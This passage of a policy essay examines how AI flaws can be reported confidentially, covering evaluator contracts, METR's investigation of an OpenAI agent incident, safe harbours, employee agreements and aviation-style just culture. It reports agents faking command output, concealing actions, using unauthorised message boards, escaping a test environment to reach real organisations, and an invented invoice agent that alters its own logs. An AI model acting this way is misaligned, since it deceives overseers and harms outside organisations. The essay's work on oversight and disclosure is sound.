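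An insurer also has a direct commercial stake in what it learns. It can raise the premium of a client that reports a flaw, exclude the flaw from future cover or decline to renew the policy. It benefits when its clients prevent accidents, so it has good reason to warn them privately. But publishing details of a client's failure could help people who are suing that client, and the insurer would have to pay the damages. Its incident records are also valuable because its competitors do not have them. An insurer would therefore fail the test of having no commercial interest more clearly than NASA or even a university would.

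Insurers could instead encourage developers to join an exchange that somebody else runs. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators set up a private institute to inspect their plants and share lessons, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the institute's ratings when setting premiums. AI insurers could offer better terms to members of SAFE without seeing their reports. If premiums depended on what members reported, however, the most candid companies would pay the most. The largest developers, which SAFE most needs, may also be rich enough to do without insurance, so a discount might do little to attract them.

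## Contracts with staff, evaluators and outside researchers

Most people in a position to report a flaw in an AI system have already agreed to limits on what they may say about it. Engineers sign confidentiality terms when a developer hires them, outside evaluators sign them to get access, and independent researchers accept a product's terms of service. A developer can rewrite all of these documents without waiting for a legislature or an industry exchange. But a contract binds only the parties that signed it, so it can't stop anyone else from taking action against a person who reports a flaw.

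### What a contract can promise

Suppose the invoice company hires an evaluator, who discovers that the agent alters its own logs. In their contract, the company can promise not to sue the evaluator for reporting this to a neutral recipient, not to cut off the evaluator's access in retaliation, and to pay the evaluator's legal costs if someone else sues. The contract would not bind the FTC, a state attorney general or a customer who lost money, and neither would the agreement between SAFE's members.

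A contract can still affect what a prosecutor can do. US anti-hacking law punishes access without authorisation, so an evaluator who attacks a company's own systems with its written permission has generally committed no offence. But the company can't authorise attacks on anyone else's systems. If a test agent escaped and broke into a bank, the evaluator could not use its contract with the invoice company as a defence. Irregular, which ran the environment from which Claude reached three real organisations, could not have used its agreement with Anthropic as a defence against them either.

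The law also limits how much confidentiality a developer can secure by contract. Courts generally refuse to enforce an agreement to conceal a crime, and an evaluator must answer a valid subpoena even if it has promised confidentiality.

### The clauses of an evaluation agreement

An evaluation agreement usually defines what is confidential and lists the permitted uses. If "confidential" means everything the evaluator learns, and the only permitted use is to perform the evaluation, the evaluator cannot warn another client whose agents have the same flaw. A better clause would add safety reporting to the permitted uses while still forbidding the evaluator to help a competitor build products. Developers also want to know that the evaluator can enforce these limits on its own staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that its researchers can view transcripts only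 from models they are authorised to access, and that most of its services accept logins only from approved devices. Such controls are not perfect, and in August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The right to report matters most for protected disclosure. The two clauses below are illustrations and do not come from real agreements.

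A weak clause might read, "The Evaluator may raise safety concerns with the Company's designated contact. The Evaluator shall not disclose Confidential Information to anyone else without the Company's prior written consent, except where the law requires disclosure."

> A strong clause could read: "If the Evaluator reasonably believes it has found a Safety Flaw, it may report the flaw and the supporting evidence to [named recipient] without the Company's consent, and must send the Company a copy within two working days. 'Safety Flaw' means any condition or behaviour of a Company system that could lead to harm, whether or not harm has occurred. The Company must not sue the Evaluator, end its access or withhold payment because of a report made in good faith. This right overrides every other confidentiality term and continues after this agreement ends."

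Under the weak clause, the evaluator could tell only the invoice company about the altered logs. If the company's contact decided that they were a minor bug, the evaluator would have to stay silent, because the AI laws do not require a report about a flaw like this one. Under the strong clause, the evaluator could send its evidence to the neutral recipient the same afternoon. This depends on how the clause defines what can be reported, since a clause limited to "incidents" would exclude a flaw seen only in testing. The company might worry about mistaken reports, but it would receive a copy and could correct them quickly. The named recipient would also have to sign its own confidentiality terms, because an agreement between the company and the evaluator does not bind the recipient.

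Publication needs a separate clause, because a developer may accept a confidential report but want time to fix the flaw before it becomes public. In software security, Google's Project Zero normally gives a vendor 90 days before it publishes a vulnerability. An AI agreement could set a similar period, starting on the day the evaluator tells the developer, so that the developer cannot extend it by withholding approval. Some flaws will still have no fix by then, and the evaluator could announce that they exist without explaining how to exploit them.

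METR used a much shorter period for its risk assessment of several developers in early 2026. It sent them a draft one week before publication, as notice rather than for approval, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But the developers could remove any non-public information about themselves, and each could withdraw partway through for any reason. METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that redactions removed some interesting details from the published text.

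A clause on compelled disclosure typically requires the evaluator to tell the developer promptly about a subpoena, hand over only what the law requires and ask for confidential treatment. Prompt notice gives the developer time to ask a court to narrow the demand. This matters to METR because the FTC intends to demand information from it. But the demand still stands after the evaluator gives notice, and a court can sometimes forbid the evaluator to tell the developer about it. The parties could reduce the risk by having the evaluator work on the developer's premises and take little material away, so that the enforcer would have to get the records from the developer. But the evaluator might then be unable to recheck its findings or defend them in public. Neither party may destroy records once it expects a legal demand for them.

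A developer can also retaliate against an evaluator without suing, by hiring somebody else next time. The evaluator would be freer to report bad news under a multi-year agreement that the developer can end early only for listed reasons.

Payment should likewise not depend on the findings. A developer could pay a fixed fee in advance or pay into a fund that someone else distributes. METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but it accepts access to models and free use of them. Its investigation at OpenAI shows how much an unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company it investigates.

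### METR's terms at OpenAI

On 28 July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies systematically record incidents in which agents misbehave and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the central questions would be what motivated the agents and how training and deployment had produced those motives.

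The next day METR agreed terms with OpenAI for an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The agreement listed seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they collaborated or concealed their actions. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, so METR could not investigate half of what it had just called central. It also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how much damage the agents had done to OpenAI's own security, and whether OpenAI's response was adequate.

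OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. METR could not examine the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could not query the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps in a draft report, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a much larger set, bringing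 the total to about 1,300. An evaluator that can publish the limits of its evidence may therefore get better evidence, because the company would prefer not to see those limits published.

METR took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts, most of which were too long for people to read in the time available. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking interfered with this work until the company provided a version without them. OpenAI also raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute. METR praises OpenAI's co-operation. But OpenAI was free to refuse each of these concessions, and a less helpful developer could have slowed the investigation without breaking any promise about access.

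The publication terms gave METR the right to describe the general scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information, and in return METR could open its public report with a statement on whether the redactions mattered. METR's private report to the company had included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

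METR also acknowledges a pressure that no payment clause would remove. Its staff knew that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and they say this influenced their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB has after an air crash. But the NTSB has a legal right to access, while an evaluator that depends on an invitation must be prepared to lose access if it refuses bad terms.

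Even on these terms, the investigation produced results that other developers could use. METR found that agents had faked the output of some of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts. All the faking it saw was small in scale, but any developer that relies on transcripts to learn what its agents have done now has reason to protect those transcripts better.

### Evaluators inside the companies

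In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies on a continuing basis. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed the idea in an essay, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. The negotiations were difficult. Both companies feared leaks of trade secrets and had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

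Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. It is creating three levels of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level.

| Level | What the evaluator can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, including the biosecurity group SecureBio | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions that it can publicly dispute |
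| Third, METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Similar to the second level |

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and it can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists these categories as customer data, material protected by attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it saw both the redacted and unredacted versions and commented briefly on the company's redaction choices.

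The exclusion for legally privileged material is reasonable, because a company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider usually loses the right to keep that advice out of court. But if Anthropic asked its lawyers to direct an internal investigation into a flaw, the most candid account of the cause might become privileged, and METR would not see it. The underlying transcripts would not become privileged just because a lawyer had read them, so an agreement could guarantee access to original records while excluding legal analysis.

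Reuters describes a right to publish, but nothing in its account allows METR to report a finding in confidence to a neutral recipient. Suppose METR discovered a way to defeat the safeguards of several companies' models. Publishing the method would help attackers, but saying nothing would leave the other companies exposed. The duty to alert the Commerce Department in the AEGIS draft would not fill this gap, because it covers only the gravest dangers.

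OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 9 October it said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. On 22 October it announced a pilot in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors its internal agents for misbehaviour. METR said they found several new vulnerabilities. It told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). A three-week test of one system is useful, but it is much less than the ongoing access Altman promised.

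Both companies also choose who evaluates them. In the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, the former Treasury official Graham Steele warns that evaluators a company hires are vulnerable to undue pressure. METR's experience at OpenAI partly supports him, since METR felt that pressure even though it wasn't paid. METR has since become less dependent on any one developer's goodwill, having raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August. Smaller evaluators would find it harder to withdraw from an evaluation.

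Government institutes also test models under agreements, but outsiders know less about the terms. In August 2024 the institute now called CAISI announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It did not publish the texts at the time. Later that year it and its British counterpart released joint reports on tests of a Claude model and OpenAI's o1, so the agreements evidently allow some publication. It is unclear whether either institute may warn one developer about a flaw it found in another's model.

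### A safe harbour for auditors

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues explain what they think a real audit would need. They observe that developers can now heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, and they call on developers and policymakers to create "targeted safe harbors" for auditing and safety research.

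The protection would cover the auditor but not the developer's own violations. It would apply to work done in good faith, provided the auditor followed established best practices. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which a safe harbour leaves an injured person with nobody to hold responsible. A developer could provide part of this protection by promising in a contract not to sue an auditor who bypasses its safeguards during an agreed test. Only legislation could restrain a regulator or another company.

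Suppose an auditor examining the invoice agent copies some of a customer's payment records as evidence that the agent altered its logs. A safe harbour could protect the auditor from a claim by the developer if the auditor followed accepted rules for handling such data, but not if the auditor ignored those rules and leaked the records. The developer would remain liable for money its agent lost. It is harder to decide whether to protect an auditor who carelessly certifies the agent as safe. Doing so would leave customers who relied on the certificate with one fewer party to sue, which is presumably the kind of gap the proposal aims to avoid.

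The condition is hard to apply today because the field has few established practices. METR staff have contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give evaluators appropriate access, but does not specify what access is appropriate. An auditor would therefore face the same uncertainty as a company whose penalty waiver depends on having acted "promptly". Brundage and colleagues propose reducing this uncertainty with an accreditation programme and a non-profit body that could discipline auditors. If a safe harbour applied to accredited auditors, an auditor would know before starting work whether it covered them.

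They would also standardise the terms of engagement so that developers could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and require waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Developers could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Only some of the auditors might see very sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The full report would go to the developer's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Where regulators receive it, engineers would need a firewall before they could speak freely to the auditors.

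### Researchers without a contract of their own

Independent researchers use AI products under the same terms of service as everyone else, with no chance to negotiate. Those terms often forbid what a safety test requires, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. A developer that dislikes the result can suspend the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and co-authors, 2024) calls for developers to make a legal commitment not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose what they find under agreed rules, and a technical commitment not to suspend their accounts for it. Because malicious users could also claim to be researchers, the paper proposes that developers let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, or at least hear appeals against suspensions. More than 350 people signed an open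 letter in support.

Such promises would remove the obstacles that developers create, which may be the main ones. In October 2024 US copyright officials rejected a request to let AI researchers bypass digital locks, partly because they thought the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' own rules and not from copyright law. The threat of prosecution has shrunk since 2022, when the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring anti-hacking charges over good-faith security research. But that policy concerns security flaws, so somebody testing whether an agent lies about its work can't be sure it applies, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors.

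Longpre and a larger group went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposing standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for researchers; disclosure programmes at every developer that cover a broad range of flaws and include legal protection; and a centre to pass each report to everyone it affects. A promise from one developer cannot replace the centre, because a prompt that defeats the safeguards of one company's model often works on others, and a researcher with permission to test the first model has none to test the rest.

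Their FLARE-AI study, published in June 2026, shows how far existing channels fall short of this. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations and compared 12 reporting systems. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which one applied. Of the four developer forms compared, three accepted reports of vulnerabilities and one, OpenAI's, accepted reports of safety incidents. An outsider who noticed the invoice agent altering its logs would have trouble deciding whether that counted as either. Of the four forms, only Anthropic's let a reporter stay anonymous. Google's programme defined four kinds of prompt attack but accepted reports of only three.

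The forms also collected very different information, from seven fields at OpenAI's bug-bounty programme to 53 at MITRE, a research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which version of a model was involved and how the user reached it, since the same model may run on a website and inside another company's product. Most forms had a field for the model's name but not for these details. A reporter can therefore complete a long form and still leave out what an engineer needs to reproduce the flaw.

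The FLARE-AI tool has six required fields, and the answers to early questions determine which later ones appear. Reporters can remain anonymous. They can send one report to several developers, co-ordinating bodies and databases, or save it as a file without sending it. Sending one report to several recipients saves effort and reduces the chance that only one affected company hears about a flaw, but the tool doesn't limit what recipients do with the report. A reporter who sends the same file to a developer and a public database has made a public disclosure, regardless of what the developer has promised.

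Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime regardless of the reason, so a researcher who saves one as proof that a model produced it may break the law. A developer's promise cannot reduce this risk, and only a legislature could provide immunity. Only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on the issue. FLARE-AI adds guidance of its own.

### What employees sign

Employees usually know about flaws before outsiders do, and their agreements are the most restrictive. A non-disclosure agreement bars them from revealing confidential information, which employers tend to define broadly enough to include test results. A non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticizing the company, even if the criticism is based entirely on public facts. An engineer bound by both could not send the altered logs to a neutral recipient, or say publicly after leaving that the invoice company ignores safety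 problems.

Employees may have to risk a great deal of money to stay free to speak. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused even though he believed the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would, and it released most former employees from the agreements. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms, and told the people who had signed them that they could raise safety concerns. Such threats can keep employees quiet even if the company never carries them out, because employees can't know that when they decide whether to speak.

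In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms over risk-related concerns. They also asked companies to set up an anonymous way to report such concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, which is very close to a neutral recipient.

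US law already overrides some confidentiality agreements, but mostly to protect reports to enforcers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. Securities rules forbid companies from impeding employees who want to contact the Securities and Exchange Commission. California's SB 53 protects certain reports to the attorney general or a federal authority. An engineer who sent the altered logs to a private neutral recipient could not rely on any of these protections. The federal trade-secrets law would not cover even a report to the government if the engineer had no reason to think the flaw was illegal. Staff are therefore safest when they report directly to the authorities that can punish their company.

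A developer could correct this by adding a version of the strong reporting clause to its employment contracts. The clause could let staff report flaws to a named recipient, provided they leave out a short list of things, such as customer data and the model's weights. If the company reports flaws promptly, its employees would rarely report them first, which should reassure managers who fear losing control over the timing.

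### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be for staff to know what they may share, even with an evaluator their employer has invited in. On 1 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the alleged misconduct included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The three were safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

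According to the researchers' account in The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak to a news site about the design of its models. Investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on the METR investigation, of passing on the information. They asked to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything, and the three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

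Korbak says the company told him that he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says that he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal on the design of future models, and that he removed company secrets from it first. Wang, by contrast, says that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, which she had done by accident and reported within minutes.

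OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details. It told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The three researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

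The public evidence does not show that OpenAI dismissed the researchers for reporting a flaw, since neither side says that the researchers took an undisclosed flaw to METR. It also does not show that the researchers leaked. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect, or it may have treated ordinary safety work as misconduct because it was embarrassed by a leak.

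The case is better evidence about unclear rules. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company was developing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and they ask it to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. His report is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable whichever side's account is true. Employees who cannot tell which conversation led to a colleague losing a job will probably avoid talking to third parties at all.

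An evaluator's contract could offer employees some protection. OpenAI could have promised in its agreement with METR not to discipline staff for answering METR's questions. Employees who had not signed the agreement might be unable to enforce that promise, though, unless it named them as beneficiaries. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk, apart from the excluded categories. A company that gives such an instruction should also name an approved messaging system that keeps records. The company could then check for leaks without searching anyone's phone, and an employee accused of saying too much could show exactly what they had said.

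## What protection should exclude: deliberate conduct, continuing danger and people at risk

A scheme that protected every report would also protect companies that created a flaw on purpose, never meant to fix it or left strangers exposed to it. European aviation law addresses this problem with the principle of "just culture", which protects individual staff who make honest mistakes but not those who are reckless. That standard is harder to apply to companies, and an AI flaw may still be dangerous when it is reported.

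### Just culture in European aviation

The idea predates its name. A presentation by the British trade union Prospect reproduces a notice from 1940, when factories were building Hurricane fighters. The notice promised leniency to a worker who revealed a fault, and warned that hiding one could have serious consequences for the worker, "not to mention the pilot".

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), the aviation law mentioned earlier, made a similar bargain compulsory across the European Union. Staff have 72 hours to make a mandatory report, normally to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to tell the authorities. The voluntary channel accepts anything else the reporter considers an actual or potential hazard, so it can cover a flaw that has not yet caused an event.

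The same protection applies to both channels. Authorities may not start proceedings over honest mistakes that only a report has revealed. If they start disciplinary or administrative proceedings for another reason, they may not use the report against the person who made it or anyone it mentions. Employers may not penalise staff because of the report either. Criminal law still takes precedence over the bar on starting proceedings, and victims can still sue.

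The protection has two exceptions. One is wilful misconduct. The other is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. A mechanic who misreads a setting and reports it later is protected, but one who signs for an inspection that never took place is not. A tired mechanic who skips a check, assuming that a colleague has done it, might or might not be protected.

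*Just culture*, guidance from Finland's transport agency Traficom, summarises the exceptions to protection as wilful misconduct or gross negligence. But countries understand gross negligence differently, and a Lund University thesis, *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), concludes that a single European understanding is unrealistic. Staff may not realise how uncertain this limit on their protection is. A leaflet from aviationreporting.eu (2024) has the slogan "I feel confident to report because I am protected", and defines unacceptable behaviour only in a footnote.

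For AI, the most useful part of the regulation may be its distinction between punishing people and preventing harm. Authorities can still take any action that safety requires, so they could ground an aircraft because of a report even though they could not use it to fine the mechanic. Companies must also act on the risks they identify. An airline has 30 days from the original report to send the authority any preliminary analysis and planned repairs, and normally three months to send the final results. If the authority considers the repairs inadequate, it must ensure that the airline does more.

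According to the European Commission's *On the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020), the number of aviation safety reports per year rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019. The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect, but the Commission could not tell how much of the fall was due to the regulation and how much to other safety measures. It is also unclear how much the promise of protection increased reporting. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) notes that people feared repercussions under the previous directive, but the new regulation also extended the duty to report to companies. Most countries store mandatory and voluntary reports together, so it is hard to tell which kind increased. Eleven countries had failed to appoint the body that should hear complaints from staff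 whose employers punish them for reporting.

### Judging a company's state of mind

The regulation defines a reporter as a natural person. Its bar on proceedings does not expressly exclude companies, so an airline might try to rely on it, but the regulation describes just culture in terms of a person's experience and training. Van Dam, Kovacova and Licu argue that just culture is also needed at the corporate level. The European Corporate Just Culture Declaration, published by the EU's railway agency, ERA (2022), is not legally binding and covers only what happens inside an organisation, not how authorities should treat the organisation itself.

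Inexperience is a reasonable excuse for a new mechanic but a poor one for a company, which chooses whom to hire and how to train them. The same event could therefore justify protecting an engineer and penalizing the employer. If an inexperienced engineer at the invoice company gave the agent permission to edit its own log, the engineer made an honest mistake. The company may have been reckless if it let an untrained person set permissions for a product that pays bills.

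It is harder to decide what a company knows. Suppose one engineer knows that the agent alters its log, a sales manager knows that customers approve payments using only the log, and nobody knows both facts. A US appeals court ruled in 1987 that jurors could combine what a bank's employees knew. Under that approach, the invoice company knew about the danger, and a large company would "know" about almost every danger. English criminal law traditionally required a senior person to have the guilty state of mind, which gives executives a reason to avoid being told.

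A better test for an AI scheme might be what the people with authority to stop the product knew, or would have known if staff had followed the company's rules on raising concerns. A company could write weak rules, so the scheme would need to set a minimum standard for them.

Investigators who apply just culture often ask whether another person with the same training would have done the same thing. This test works for pilots because there are thousands of them and they share detailed procedures. If only eight companies build the most capable AI systems, and all of them release models with the same weakness, the test could excuse a bad practice because it is common.

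The following five cases are invented. In each one, a use bar, privilege and a sanction waiver cover the developer's report unless an exception applies.

### A release after the report

Suppose a developer finds that the filter meant to stop its model from writing malicious code fails in one test out of 20. It reports the problem, but a week later it releases the model with the filter unchanged because a rival is about to launch a product. Southwest Airlines did something similar in 2007, when it disclosed missed inspections but kept flying the aircraft.

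A rule on intent should treat the faulty filter and the release separately. The filter may have been an honest mistake, so the report should stay protected as far as the filter is concerned. But the company knew about the problem when it decided to release the model. If the bar on using the report also covered the release, an enforcer would lose the best proof of what the company knew, and filing the report would have made the release legally safer.

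A strict rule could remove protection from any company that releases a model with a flaw it has already reported. All current models have known weaknesses, so developers would probably report them only after launch, if at all. A lenient rule would bring in more reports, but some companies would file them to protect themselves before taking a risk.

A better rule would remove protection from the release only if the company had no credible plan to contain the flaw, for example by monitoring requests for malicious code. The enforcer could then use the report to show what the company knew on 10 June, but not to punish the original mistake. The enforcer should judge the plan by what was known at the time, because every failed plan would look reckless in hindsight.

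### A break-in that the owner has not noticed

During a test, an agent used a stolen password to enter a small haulage company's computer system. The developer has stopped the agent and told the recipient. The haulage company has not noticed the break-in, the password still works, and the agent left a copy of it on a public website.

The haulage company is still at risk whatever the developer intended, so protection should depend on the developer telling the company at once. SAFE's draft would require notice as soon as possible. But owners can be hard to reach, as Anthropic learned in July, so a rule should name someone who can help find them, such as the national computer emergency team.

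A developer that tells the owner about a flaw is informing someone who might sue. The law can't reasonably stop the owner from suing, but it can stop enforcers from using the notice against the developer. German data-protection law has a similar limit. EU rules require a company to notify the regulator of certain data breaches and, if the risk is high, the people affected. In Germany, authorities can use those notices to fine or prosecute the company only with its consent.

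If a developer lost all its protection for notifying the owner late, a company that was unsure whether its agent had broken into a system might prefer not to find out. If developers could choose whether to notify the owner, they might report more break-ins to the recipient, but the recipient would then knowingly leave strangers exposed, and the scheme would probably not survive the first time one of them found out. The recipient should therefore tell the owner itself if the developer has not done so within, say, 24 hours. It would need to explain which account to close and which records to check, but could leave out the developer's analysis of why the agent did it.

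### The day before publication

Executives at the invoice company learn that a newspaper will publish a story about the altered logs tomorrow. They send the recipient a full report tonight and claim the waiver.

The EPA would refuse full relief, because a company must report before a regulator would probably have learned of the violation anyway. The earlier example shows the reason for this rule. With a 20% chance of discovery, the invoice company can expect to pay $8 million if it reports immediately with a waiver and privilege. If a last-minute report still earns the waiver, the company can expect to pay the same amount by waiting, because it will pay only the damages if someone finds out. Waiting is still cheaper overall, because there is an 80% chance that nobody will find out and the company will avoid the staff time and lost sales of reporting. Executives should therefore wait as long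 as they expect some warning before publication.

If a strict rule removed all protection once an outsider knew about the flaw, an employee could end the company's protection by calling a journalist on the second day of an honest investigation. The company would then have no reason to tell the recipient anything, and other developers would have to rely on the journalist, who might not know what caused the flaw.

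If the deadline runs from discovery, no one has to decide why the executives reported. If the law allows ten days and the engineers found the flaw eight days ago, the company is on time and the newspaper makes no difference. If they found it four months ago, the company is late and should lose the waiver, but a use bar should still cover the engineers' analysis. The European Union regulation is harsher on individuals. Under it, someone who had a duty to report an event, deliberately did not, and is mentioned in a colleague's report of it should lose protection and face a penalty.

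### An evaluator and a developer who disagree

An outside evaluator concludes that a model due for release in four days could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The developer's biologists reply that the model gets a crucial step wrong. Both sides have tested the model and believe they are right.

Suppose a two-week delay would cost $20 million and a release could cause $1 billion of harm. The delay is worth its cost if the chance of that harm is above 2%. The evaluator and the developer could agree that the chance is 5% and still disagree about the release, because the developer would pay for the whole delay but might pay for only a small part of the harm. The developer's judgement should therefore not be final, even if its biologists know more about the model.

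If the evaluator could trigger a warning alone, however, it might do so whenever it was unsure, as it might under Anthropic's draft bill. Developers would then invite less cautious evaluators or show evaluators less. METR has acknowledged that worries about future access affected its judgement calls at OpenAI. If the evaluator and the developer both had to agree, there would be no warning in the cases that most needed one.

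A panel of specialists, chosen before any dispute, could decide within two days. If it could not decide, the warning should go to an authority that can delay the release, because a mistaken delay is easier to reverse than an outbreak. As in European aviation, the authority should be able to use the evidence to prevent harm but not to fine the developer. The developer would lose some control over its release date but would have less reason to keep evidence from the evaluator.

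### Three reports and no repair

The invoice company reports in January that its agent alters its logs. It files almost the same report in April and July. Customers are still using the agent.

The EPA denies relief for repeat violations, and European aviation authorities can insist on a repair. A neutral recipient can't insist on a repair, and an AI company may have tried and failed to fix the flaw. Requiring a fix would punish companies for reporting the hardest problems, which other developers most need to hear about.

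The rule could instead require containment. The invoice company may not know how to stop its agent from trying to rewrite the log, but it can take away the agent's permission to edit it. After the January report, the company would have 30 days to contain the flaw or explain why it could not. If it had done nothing by April, it would lose the waiver for any harm after the deadline. By July, the recipient should tell an enforcer which product had the flaw and that the company had missed its deadline, but keep the engineers' explanations confidential.

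If protection ended automatically when a company reported the same flaw a second time, the company would probably not send the second report, or would describe the flaw differently enough to make it look new. But if protection never ended, the company would find it easier to keep reporting the flaw than to repair it, and the recipient would collect evidence of a danger that customers didn't know about.

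### When the recipient knows of a grave danger

A neutral recipient cannot halt a model, which is partly why developers talk to it. Suppose a developer reports in confidence that its publicly available model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The recipient's analysts believe people could die, but the developer refuses to withdraw the model during the six weeks a fix will take.

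If confidentiality were absolute, the analysts could only try to persuade the developer to act. Supporters would argue that the public is no worse off, because without the promise of secrecy the analysts would never have heard about the danger. That is true only if nobody else would have raised the alarm. An evaluator or engineer who would otherwise have warned the authorities might stay silent, believing that the analysts were dealing with it. An analyst might also break the promise, and a leak would frighten other developers more than an exception they had known about from the start.

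Another answer is a narrow duty to warn. In 1969 a patient in California told his psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the patient and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. In 1976 the state's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim, even if this means breaking confidentiality.

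Many states adopted similar rules, which may have discouraged some patients from speaking. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared states that adopted such laws at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. He attributed the increase to some dangerous patients avoiding treatment, or hiding their intentions, when they know a therapist must report them. This is one study, and the states may have differed in other ways. Developers are unlike patients, but their lawyers would immediately notice a duty to warn, so it could discourage them from disclosing too.

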